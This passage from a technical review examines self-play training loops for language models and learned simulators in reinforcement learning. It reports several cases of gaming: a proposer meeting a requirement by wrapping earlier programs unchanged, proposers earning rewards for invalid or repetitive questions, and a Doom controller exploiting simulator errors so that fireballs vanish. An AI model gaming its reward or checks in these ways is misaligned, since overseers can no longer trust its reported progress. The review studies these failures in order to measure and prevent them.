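Li, He and colleagues followed R-Zero over five rounds and measured repetition by comparing how questions are solved. The questions within each round became more alike, and new questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds. Yet the average penalty from R-Zero's diversity check fell from round to round, which suggests growing variety.

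They also asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of its three closest predecessors. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Both percentages are probably too high, since GPT-4o's instructions were to count two problems as duplicates if they need the same technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The stock of earlier questions also grows every round, so close matches become easier to find even if the proposer doesn't change.

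Li, Huang and colleagues, who developed R-Quest, had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's filtered round-five questions by their mathematical set-up and task. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample, and clustering by BLEU split the largest type into 22 clusters. That type must include at least 40 of the 200 questions, so if they had all been in one cluster, each would have received a penalty of at least 0.2. Splitting exactly 40 questions evenly among 22 clusters would reduce the penalty to about 0.01. An uneven split would reduce it less, so we can't work out the actual penalty from the number of clusters alone. In a similar count over five rounds, the five largest types grew from 17% of the sample in round one to 69% in round five.

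Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, found the same narrowing without asking a model to judge duplicates. He divided a standard collection of competition problems into 128 topic clusters and assigned each generated question to the nearest one. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters and R-Zero's into 65. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, nearly fifty times the average per cluster, which works out to about 39% of the total.

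Almost all the questions in that cluster ask for the smallest n for which 1 + x + … + xⁿ is divisible by a given polynomial. The answer is 3 for x³ + x² + x + 1 and 7 for x⁴ + 1, and both follow from the same argument about roots of unity. A solver that has learned this argument gains little from the next few hundred examples.

### Why suitable difficulty doesn't ensure variety

R-Zero's questions stayed near the intended difficulty while their topics narrowed. Just before training on each round's questions, the solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 48% of them in round one, 53% in round two and 45% in round three. These rates don't show how many topics the questions covered.

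The solver's progress should discourage some repetition. As the solver masters a type of question, its answers agree more often and the proposer earns less for that type. However, the proposer can restore the disagreement by using larger numbers or adding a condition. Invalid questions may keep earning rewards even without such changes.

The repetition penalty also doesn't account for earlier batches. Suppose the proposer concentrates on divisor problems in one round, and the penalty pushes it towards counting problems in the next. The new batch then contains few divisor problems, so going back to them would be penalized very little, even if the solver has already trained on thousands. The proposer can keep alternating between the two types as long as neither dominates a single batch.

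Repetition also makes the effects of wrong labels less likely to cancel out. If 400 wrong labels each push the weights by one unit in unrelated directions, the combined push is about √400, or 20 units. If 160 of those labels come from one type of question and all push in the same direction, those 160 alone move the weights 160 units. Real updates lie somewhere between these extremes.

### Comparing solutions and remembering past questions

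R-Diverse changes both what the penalty compares and how far back the comparison goes. For each question, a separate coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes a short Python function that solves it. The function takes the question's numbers as inputs and uses neutral variable names, which removes story details such as houses and mayors. Another model turns the function into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. R-Diverse measures the similarity of two questions by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. It uses this measure instead of BLEU to cluster each batch.

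It also stores the vectors of questions that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds. A new question pays an additional penalty:

memory penalty = ½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25)

where m is its similarity to the closest stored question and a is its average similarity to all of them. The term with m discourages copies of individual questions, and the term with a discourages questions from areas that the proposer has already covered heavily. With m = 0.9 and a = 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, half of the largest difficulty reward in R-Diverse. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills as the topics change.

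In the tests by Li, He and colleagues, R-Diverse improved in every round, while R-Zero declined after its third.

| Mathematics average | Untrained | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 49.07 | 42.9 | 50.68 | 52.59 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 54.69 | 53.1 | 55.40 | 56.46 |

The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, even though there were more and more old questions they could match. The 4B model scored only 49.62 without the memory penalty and the replay of old questions, and 50.50 with the memory but without the comparison of programs.

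The size of the improvement is uncertain. More than half of the 4B model's 3.5-point lead over R-Zero's best score comes from two AIME competition papers, which have only 30 problems each. On one of them, R-Diverse's score rose from 2.19 in round two to 16.04 in round four, then fell to 11.04 in round five. When Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description, its best average in five rounds was 49.82, only 0.72 points above R-Zero's. *OCNR* (2026) also attributes later declines to an overly familiar range of problems, and its method rewards questions unlike those in a record of past training. When Li, Huang and colleagues tested that method, its best average was 49.57. Mishra's bonus for questions from rarely visited topics, used alone, raised the score on a 500-problem test by 0.86 points, or about four problems.

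R-Diverse doesn't address invalid questions. It instructs the coding model to guess the most likely meaning of a flawed question and write a program anyway, so an ambiguous question can pass as new if its program is unusual. Replay reuses the labels that earlier solvers voted for. Since R-Zero's labels were more accurate in its first rounds, some of replay's 1.41-point benefit in the 4B model may come from better labels instead of remembered skills.

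### Checking a few pairs at a time

R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the base model to check whether two questions are versions of the same exercise. A batch has up to 2,048 questions, so checking every pair would take about 2.1 million comparisons. R-Quest instead compares each question with K others drawn at random from the batch, with K = 8 in the standard version. A single match reduces the proposer's reward for that question to zero.

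If a fraction p of the other questions are of the same type as a given question, each comparison has probability 1 − p of not being a match, so the question passes all K comparisons with probability about (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Share of the batch, p | R-Zero's penalty, one cluster | R-Zero's penalty, twenty equal clusters | Chance of passing, K = 8 | Chance of passing, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 66% | 44% |
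| 10% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.01 | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.015 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.03% |

Rewording a question doesn't improve these odds unless the judge misses the repetition. The check also puts a soft limit on each type of question. The expected number of passing questions of one type is proportional to p(1 − p)ᴷ, which is highest at p = 1/(K + 1), or about 11% for K = 8. Above that share, adding more questions of the type reduces the number that pass.

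The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly matches unrelated questions 5% of the time, a completely new question fails the check about a third of the time at K = 8. The check compares questions only within a batch, so it can't stop the proposer from repeating an exercise from an earlier round.

With K = 8, the five largest question types made up 24% of R-Quest's round-five sample, against 69% for R-Zero. Doubling K to 16 reduced their share further, most clearly in round four, where it fell from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the solver scored lower in mathematics throughout. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar exercises, from which the solver could still have learned.

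### Repetition and invalid questions as causes of the decline

Li, Huang and colleagues continued training the 4B model for ten rounds. R-Zero peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below the untrained model. R-Quest scored above R-Zero's peak in every round and ended at its best score of 51.92, which is 5.75 points above the untrained model.

R-Quest checks questions for both validity and novelty. Without the validity check, the solver eventually collapsed, even though the proposer still lost its reward when it repeated questions. The solver declined more gently without the novelty check and still performed better than the untrained model. In this comparison, invalid questions appear to contribute more to the late collapse than repeated ones.

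The difference is smaller over the first five rounds. The best mathematics average was 49.10 with neither check, 50.27 with only the novelty check, 51.02 with only the validity check and 51.64 with both. Together the checks added 2.54 points, less than the sum of their separate gains, 3.09. This could mean that both checks remove some of the same questions, such as many copies of one broken exercise, but differences this small may also be noise.

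R-Diverse improved steadily without a validity check, but its test lasted only five rounds, so it is weak evidence that repetition is the main problem. R-Quest without the validity check also did well early on and collapsed later, and R-Diverse might do the same in a longer run.

The ten-round comparison also has a weakness. The run without the novelty check kept R-Quest's practice questions, so their trusted answers may explain some of the effect credited to rejecting invalid questions.

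## Absolute Zero: self-set coding tasks checked by running the code

R-Zero takes its labels from the solver's own votes, so a common mistake can be labelled correct. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter instead. Its model writes short programs, the interpreter runs them, and the results serve as the answer key. The same model proposes and solves the tasks. It received one example program and no training problems, but it had already learned from a great deal of human-written code.

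### One program, three kinds of task

Each task starts from a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The proposer writes the program and the input, and the interpreter computes the output. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to work out the rest.

Suppose the proposer writes a function f(n) that counts the whole numbers from 1 to n divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. For the input 100, it returns 41.

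In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input 100 and has to predict the output. It can't run the code, so it has to trace the steps in words. A solver that overlooks "but not by both" answers 47, which is marked wrong even if all its attempts agree.

In an abduction task, the solver sees the program and the output 41 and must find an input that produces it. The interpreter runs the program on the solver's answer and compares the outputs. Both 100 and 101 therefore count as correct, since 101 is divisible by neither 3 nor 5.

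In an induction task, the solver must write the program. The proposer takes a stored program, writes more inputs for it and adds a short message as a hint. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs. If those pairs map 5 to 2, 10 to 5 and 12 to 6, a program that counts every multiple of 3 or 5 up to the input fits them all. A hidden pair with input 15 can expose the mistake, because the correct output is 6 and the faulty program returns 7.

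### What running the code guarantees

A new program has to pass three checks. It must run without an error and return something. It must not use certain Python modules, including those for random numbers, dates and system functions. Finally, it must give the same output when the interpreter runs it twice on the same input. A function that adds 1 to a global counter each time it is called and returns the total would fail this last check.

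Two runs can't prove that a program is deterministic. A program that returns one value 95% of the time and another 5% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing (0.95² + 0.05²). The ban on random-number modules should make such programs rare. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which studies the same output-prediction task, lists other sources of ambiguity, such as rounding in decimal numbers and the order in which Python prints a set.

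Apart from such cases, the recorded output is correct for that program and input, even if the program doesn't do what the proposer intended. If the proposer forgets the condition "but not by both", the program returns 47 for an input of 100, and 47 is the right answer to the deduction task. The same slip in the answer key to a question written in words would teach the solver a mistake. A proposal that fails the checks earns −1, whereas an invalid question in R-Zero can earn the full reward.

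Induction tasks have a weaker guarantee because nothing checks the proposer's message, which can describe a different program from the one that produced the outputs. Even when the message is accurate, several programs may fit both it and the visible pairs, so a reasonable answer may fail on the hidden pairs.

Running the code also doesn't test whether a task is useful. Zhao and colleagues show an abduction proposal whose plan describes rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list. The program reads only the list's length, so any list of twenty elements produces the recorded output. Other programs contain global variables that reveal the answer. Zhao and colleagues tried removing these variables, but performance fell, so they kept them.

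Poor tasks can also persist. Every valid triplet goes into a store, whatever reward it earned. The proposer's prompt for each new deduction or abduction task includes six stored examples, and training draws on the store when a batch has too few valid new tasks. A pointless program can therefore influence proposals long after the proposer wrote it.

*Survive or Collapse* tested what happens without execution by comparing seven versions of the loop, which differed in whether execution filtered the tasks and whether each role's reward depended on the true output. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises the result as collapse by default when either the filter or the link to true outputs fails. Collapse came sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs but the solver's did not, probably because such a proposer finds tasks the solver gets wrong, and the solver then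 trains on its own wrong answers.

### The proposer's reward and the noise in it

The solver attempts each proposed task eight times, and the share of correct attempts sets the proposer's reward:

reward = 0 if none or all of the attempts are correct
reward = 1 − solve rate otherwise

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward. It is highest for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, whereas the p(1 − p) rule gives its highest reward at four in eight.

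| Correct attempts out of eight | Absolute Zero | p(1 − p) | R-Zero's difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard error measures how far an estimated solve rate typically falls from the true rate, p:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

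for n independent attempts. At p = 0.5 and n = 8 it is 0.18, or 18 percentage points. *TLA-Prover* (2026) uses the same formula to show that a test with six problems has a standard error of about 20 points, too large to tell a real improvement from luck. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts, so Absolute Zero would need 32 attempts per task to bring it down to 9 points.

The noise often reverses the order of two tasks. A task with a true solve rate of 0.25 should get a higher reward than one with a true solve rate of 0.5, but with eight attempts at each, it gets a lower reward about 19% of the time. In roughly half of those cases, the solver fails the harder task all eight times, so the reward for that task is zero.

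Most of this error averages out over many proposals, but the error caused by the zero-reward rule doesn't. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) describes a similar bias, which tends to make its counts of sometimes-solved tasks too low. In Absolute Zero, a task with true solve rate p earns on average

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This average is highest at p ≈ 0.26, where it is 0.65. At p = 0.05 it is only 0.29, although the formula 1 − p would give 0.95. Sampling noise thus discourages the proposer from setting nearly impossible tasks. With 64 attempts, the estimates would be more accurate, but the solve rate that maximizes the average would fall to about 0.06.

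### Results and the proposer's share of them

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, with the two fields weighted equally in the overall score. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B improved its overall score from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on code. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter coding model and by 13.2 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

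The 7B coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparison model trained on human-written problems, but the two were trained from different starting models. The comparison model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from that same model. Some individual scores are also based on few questions. The coding model's 13.3-point gain on the 2024 AIME, for example, amounts to four more correct answers out of 30.

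Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the ordinary 7B model only as a solver, it scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for full training and 39.8 for the untrained model. Solver training alone therefore produced 5.6 of the 7 points gained, although the proposer still changed as the solver learned because both roles share one network. Removing the stored examples from the proposer's instructions lowered the score more, to 43.8. This suggests that the variety of starting examples mattered more than the proposer's reward, if such small differences are reliable.

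### Where the report of trivial tasks comes from

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to generate trivial problems such as f(x) = x. In the original paper, Zhao and colleagues report a drift towards trivial programs only in a variant they abandoned. The program f(x) = x is the example they supplied to start the loop.

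In that variant, about half the proposals had to use one to three earlier programs as components. Zhao and colleagues hoped that programs would become more complex as each built on the last. Instead, the model often wrote programs that just called an earlier program, g, and returned its result unchanged, which met the requirement without adding any difficulty.

The reward discourages f(x) = x but not a program that merely returns g(x). A capable solver predicts the output of f(x) = x in all eight attempts, so the proposer earns nothing. But the copy is about as hard to predict as g. If the solver gets g right in two of eight attempts, the proposer can earn 0.75 for the copy, as much as for a new program of the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggested running the code to detect and penalise such copies, but left this for later work.

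Absolute Zero also reports "potential collapse" when the proposer's examples were chosen from recent programs, but gives no details. A run of similar programs could then lead the proposer to write more like them, whereas the standard system samples evenly from all stored programs.

In the standard run, all the measures of program complexity and variety rose. One of the variety measures is the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree, a diagram of its structure, into another's. Like R-Zero's wording penalty, it can count superficial changes as variety, because adding pointless steps also increases the number of edits. Zhao and colleagues found that the proposer's programs were slightly more complex than the solver's for the same functions, and suggested that the proposer often made its code look more convoluted.

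### Harder tasks within the base model's range

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied Absolute Zero on coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. To measure difficulty, they collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had the trained and untrained 7B models answer each one eight times. Tasks from later in training were harder and got longer answers. This is better evidence of rising difficulty than R-Zero's falling scores, which could reflect invalid questions or wrong labels. But a deduction task can also be harder only because the program is longer or more convoluted.

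Chae and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's next token is. Entropy fell during training at both model sizes, so the models explored fewer alternatives. It fell more slowly in a 3B model that received no updates for its proposer role. Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared network. Throughout standard training, the proposer's output remained less predictable than the solver's.

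To test whether training added new abilities, they used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose training raises a model's pass@1 on a problem from 5% to 50%. The untrained model already had a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Measuring pass@k at a large k therefore shows whether the untrained model could already find answers it rarely gave.

The trained models did better at small k and the untrained ones did better at large k, so training seems to have made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. The untrained models' advantage at large k wasn't statistically significant, so the results don't show that training removed abilities.

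Chae and colleagues also offer a proof that Absolute Zero can't go beyond the base model. Each update reweights answers that the model itself produces, so an answer with zero probability keeps zero probability. But language models give almost every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so this argument rules out very little. A second version of the proof covers very unlikely answers by limiting how much their total probability can grow in a single update, but that limit compounds. If the limit were a factor of 1.05 per update, it would be a factor of about 40 billion after 500 updates. The pass@k results are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

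Finally, they lowered the target difficulty by replacing the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a solve rate of 0.5, as R-Zero's does. Entropy barely changed, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. One usual argument for a 50% target, that it avoids the vanishing advantages of GRPO, doesn't apply directly to Absolute Zero, because its update rule compares each score with the batch average for that role and task type. The proposer's reward also had little room to affect the results, because training the solver alone produced most of Zhao and colleagues' gain. That result also counts against Chae and colleagues' conclusion that the proposer is the critical component.

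### Whether each round contains more to learn

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play advances only if each round's data contains more learnable information than the last. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), their source for the idea of learnable information, calls it epiplexity. It is the amount of reusable structure that a learner with limited size and computing time can extract from data. Random digits contain almost none, because learning some of them doesn't help predict the rest. A thousand copies of "1 + 1 = 2" also contain very little. A thousand varied programs with their outputs may contain a lot, if the learner can pick up the patterns.

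To estimate it, Liu and colleagues train a model on the data and measure how much better it becomes at predicting each token:

learnable information ≈ sum over all tokens of (loss before learning from the token − loss after training)

Loss here is the number of bits needed to encode a token using the model's predictions. If it falls from 5 bits to 2, the token contributes 3 bits. The model makes several passes through the data, and Liu and colleagues use the total from the pass with the best combined score for the amount learned and the error on held-out data. This limits how much memorisation can inflate the estimate.

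In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, stronger proposers produced data with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained far more of it than the other two task types. The estimated amount rose with the size of the model doing the learning and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data.

The second experiment ran Absolute Zero's algorithm on a 3B Qwen2.5 model for nine iterations.

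| Task type | Solver reward, first to last iteration | Proposer reward, first to last iteration | Learnable information in each iteration, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.296 to −0.150 | −0.781 to −0.332 | 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77, 474 |
| Abduction | 0.147 to 0.941 | −0.152 to −0.458 | 49, 49, 49, 163, 50, 178, 181, 183, 49 |
| Deduction | −0.036 to 0.318 | −0.065 to 0.040 | 146, 156, 149, 157, 45, 45, 152, 152, 160 |

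Liu and colleagues conclude that rewards can rise while learnable information fluctuates. Most of the rewards rose, but the proposer's reward for abduction fell.

The fluctuations look suspicious because every induction estimate is either about 77,000 bits or about 460,000 to 474,000, and the other two task types show similar gaps. The data is unlikely to have lost five-sixths of its structure in one iteration and regained almost exactly the same amount two iterations later. More likely, the best-scoring pass switched between an early one and a later one, which gives a larger total because later passes reduce the training loss further. Liu and colleagues don't report which pass each estimate came from.

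The abduction rewards are more informative. Absolute Zero gives a correct answer 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1, so an average of 0.941 means that the solver got 96% to 97% of its answers right. If every task had that solve rate, all eight attempts would succeed about three-quarters of the time, and the proposer would earn nothing in those cases. Valid tasks never earn less than zero, so the proposer's average of −0.458 implies that at least 46% of its abduction proposals were penalized. By the end, the abduction proposer often failed to write acceptable tasks, and the tasks in training were very easy for the solver. The tasks may have become easier, or the solver may have improved.

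Scores on a fixed test would help settle that, and they are also needed to show the central claim, that progress stopped when learnable information stopped growing. Liu and colleagues say the solver's ability declined, but they give no test scores for the nine iterations. They also used only one model, a 3B. Zhao and colleagues saw progress level off at that size on tasks like those in training, while their 7B and 14B models kept improving.

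Liu and colleagues call their experiments diagnostic. They acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that it can't replace accuracy because a model can learn structure that doesn't help it solve tasks. A direct test would be to train identical solvers on sets of tasks with the same size and average solve rate but different amounts of learnable information, then compare their scores on problems from outside the loop.

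## Learned simulators in reinforcement learning: how prediction errors grow and get exploited

Absolute Zero runs each program to find out what it returns, which takes almost no compute. Running a robot for millions of steps is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a network, called a learned simulator or world model, to predict what the environment would do, then train a policy on the predictions. The simulator only approximates the environment's rules, so a policy can earn rewards in it for behaviour that would fail in reality.

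### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a learned simulator of a level from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of Doom played with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current numbers, the chosen action and its memory of the game so far. These predictions were enough to simulate the game without running Doom. A small controller with 1,088 parameters chose the actions. They trained it entirely in the simulator, using an evolutionary method that tries many variations of the parameters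 and favours those that keep the player alive longest.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all during some runs. If a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it disappear, which no movement can do in the real game. The controller had access to the second network's memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

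Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to make the tricks less reliable. The second network gives probabilities for several possible continuations, and a temperature setting controls how widely the simulator samples from them. At higher temperatures, fireballs move less predictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
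|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller could get a near-perfect score without learning to play or to exploit the simulator. In the real game, it did about as well as random play, which scores 210. Raising the temperature therefore both brought the fireballs back and made the simulator harder to exploit.

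Scores in the learned game fell steadily as the temperature rose, while scores in the real game peaked at a temperature of 1.15. Finding the best temperature therefore required tests in the real game.

### How prediction errors accumulate

A simulator that predicts one step at a time uses each prediction as the input for the next. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can make small errors grow. Suppose a simulator is 98% accurate when tested on single steps, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that a 50-step trajectory contains no error is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 100 steps, it is about 13%.

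How much harm an error does depends on whether the environment amplifies small differences or dampens them. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a bound:

error after n steps ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Here Δ is the largest error in a single step, and K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. After 50 steps, the bound is about 10Δ for K = 0.9, 50Δ for K = 1 and 1,164Δ for K = 1.1. A marble settling into a bowl behaves like the K = 0.9 case, and a pole balanced on its end behaves like the K = 1.1 case.

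Accuracy over one step can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy over many. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of training a simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The first trains the simulator to predict each step from the recorded state before it. The second has it continue from its own predictions for eight steps and compares the results with the recording. The second method had lower errors after 368 steps on all ten recordings, each held out from training in turn, but the first was more accurate one step ahead. In another test, Singh removed 30% of a simulator's weights. At one step, the simulator kept 90% of its advantage over a forecast of no change, but at 100 steps it kept only 39%.

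### How policies exploit the simulator's mistakes

A policy can exploit a simulator's mistakes even when errors don't accumulate. Training searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, and the prediction can be high because the behaviour is good or because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 50 points, and the simulator's estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 66. With only ten plans, the highest estimate would be about 58, so searching more plans makes the overestimate larger.

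Errors also tend to be larger in situations that are rare in the training data. A simulator can be accurate on average over that data and still be badly wrong in the states that a policy learns to reach. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a learned simulator that showed a robot lifting a cup and emptying it into a bin. In a physics simulator, the same actions failed to pick up the cup. If training rewards the predicted outcome, the policy learns to repeat the failed grasp.

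Compounding errors affect even a fixed policy, and can make its predicted reward too high or too low. Exploitation biases the predicted reward of the chosen behaviour upwards. Errors accumulate less in shorter simulations, but a policy can still exploit a reward that is falsely predicted in a single step.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much a policy's total reward can differ between the real environment and a simulator. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it (this is Satinder Singh, not the author of the robot audit). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it under these assumptions:

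- The environment and the simulator have the same states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.
- The same policy runs in both, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- At every state, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R.
- At every state, the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_T. Misplacing 2% of the probability gives a total of 0.04, because 2% is missing in one place and added in another.

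If each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by γ, the policy's total rewards differ by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. An error in the reward affects only the step where it occurs, so the total error grows in proportion to the horizon. A wrong transition puts the trajectory in the wrong state, which can change every later reward. Because this can happen at any step, the total error can grow with the square of the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.02 changes the total reward by at most 2 points, while the limit for misplacing 2% of the transition probability is 198 points.

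That limit is useless, because the total reward can't exceed 100. Lobel and Parr show that the standard formula counts more misplaced probability than exists. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, or 0.98ᵗ in this example. Their improved bound is about 66 points. No smaller bound can hold in general, because the error reaches this size when a robot has a 2% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing after a fall, but the simulator predicts that it never falls and always earns the full reward.

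The simulator may overestimate the policy that performs best in simulation and underestimate the policy that is actually best. The bound on how much worse the first policy is than the second is therefore twice the bound on the error for a single policy.

A more serious limitation is that the lemma requires the simulator to be accurate at every state, while a learned simulator is usually accurate only on average over its training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that uses the average error instead and adds a term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

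Kearns and Singh had already dealt with unfamiliar states in their algorithm. When it plans for reward, it treats every state with too little data as a dead end worth nothing, so a plan can't score well by going there. It makes a separate plan to visit those states and collect data. However, the method depends on counting visits to each state, which is impractical when the states are camera images.

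### MBPO and short simulated branches

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which limits how long each simulation runs. The policy acts in the real environment, and MBPO stores the resulting transitions. It trains several networks on them to predict the next state and reward. MBPO then picks stored states at random and simulates k steps of the current policy from each, using a randomly chosen network at every step. The policy trains on these short branches. Because each branch starts from a stored state, it can begin 700 steps into a task without simulating the earlier steps.

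Janner and colleagues derive a bound for this scheme. After combining two of its terms, it is

real return ≥ branched return − 2r[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

where the branched return is the return under the branching scheme and r is the largest possible reward. ε_π measures how much the current policy's action probabilities can differ from those of the policy that supplied the starting states. ε_m is the simulator's error per step in the states the current policy visits. Longer branches give the current policy more time to move away from the old policy's states, which reduces the first term, but they also add simulator error, which increases the second.

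Adding a step to a branch of length k improves the bound only if γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the bound is best at 11 steps if ε_m is 0.09 and at 69 steps if it is 0.05. If ε_m is 0.10 or more, the bound is best without the simulator.

These lengths shouldn't be taken literally. In the 11-step example, the bound allows a gap of almost 2,000 points when the maximum return is 100. The simulator's error under the current policy is also hard to know in advance. Janner and colleagues first estimated it as the error on old data plus 2ε_π. This estimate always exceeds ε_π, so the best branch length was always zero. They justified using the simulator by measuring how its error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly for simulators trained on more data.

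The experiments are better evidence for short branches. On Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator, the best schedule increased the branch length from 1 to 15 steps during training. Branches fixed at one step kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as the same learning method did after 3 million steps without a learned simulator.

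Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited the learned simulator's errors. A trained Hopper policy's returns in the learned simulator correlated highly with its returns in the environment, and on other tasks the learned simulator tended to underestimate returns. This suggests that short branches can prevent serious exploitation. But the environments were physics programs that supplied exact positions and speeds, which are easier to predict than camera images.

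Later methods vary where branches start and how long they run. *WoVR* (2026) starts simulations from key moments in a robot's task, so that errors don't build up before the decisive contact. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts the length of simulations to the simulator's uncertainty, which requires a useful estimate of that uncertainty. In Singh's audit, disagreement among five predictors ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. However, it underestimated their size, as only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate.

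### Retraining on real data and on simulated data

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed running the latest controller in the real environment, retraining the simulator on the new recordings, and repeating. In Doom, this could correct the disappearing fireballs. The controller would try its trick in the real game, the fireball would keep coming, and the simulator would train on an example that contradicts its prediction.

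MBPO retrains its simulator on fresh data in this way, and *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, which does the same on physical robots. The new data matter most when they cover the states the changed policy visits. *Live in the Moment* (2022) fitted the simulator more closely to the current policy, and its accumulated errors on Hopper were much smaller than those of MBPO's simulator.

Fresh data correct a simulator's overestimates more readily than its underestimates. When the simulator overrates a behaviour, the policy tries it and the real result exposes the mistake. But training steers the policy away from behaviours the simulator underrates, so the data that would correct those mistakes may never arrive. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the controller for reaching states that the simulator predicts badly.

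Better predictions don't guarantee that a simulator will be better for training policies. Singh made 18 copies of the published ANYmal D simulator and trained them further on data from a new physics model of the robot. All 18 predicted the physics model's behavior more accurately than the original simulator did, both one and eight steps ahead. But policies trained in 13 of them failed, while the original simulator could produce policies that walked. Singh worked alone, built the physics model by hand and used no real robot, so the result may not carry over to other systems.

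Retraining a simulator on its own output can help or harm, depending on what it is trained to match. Feeding predictions back as inputs helps when the results are compared with real recordings, as in the eight-step training. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses a related method for robot videos. Its simulator continues from frames it generated earlier, and training pushes the results towards those of a frozen model trained on robot recordings. Because that model is frozen, the simulator's errors can't change it, but the simulator may learn errors the model already makes.

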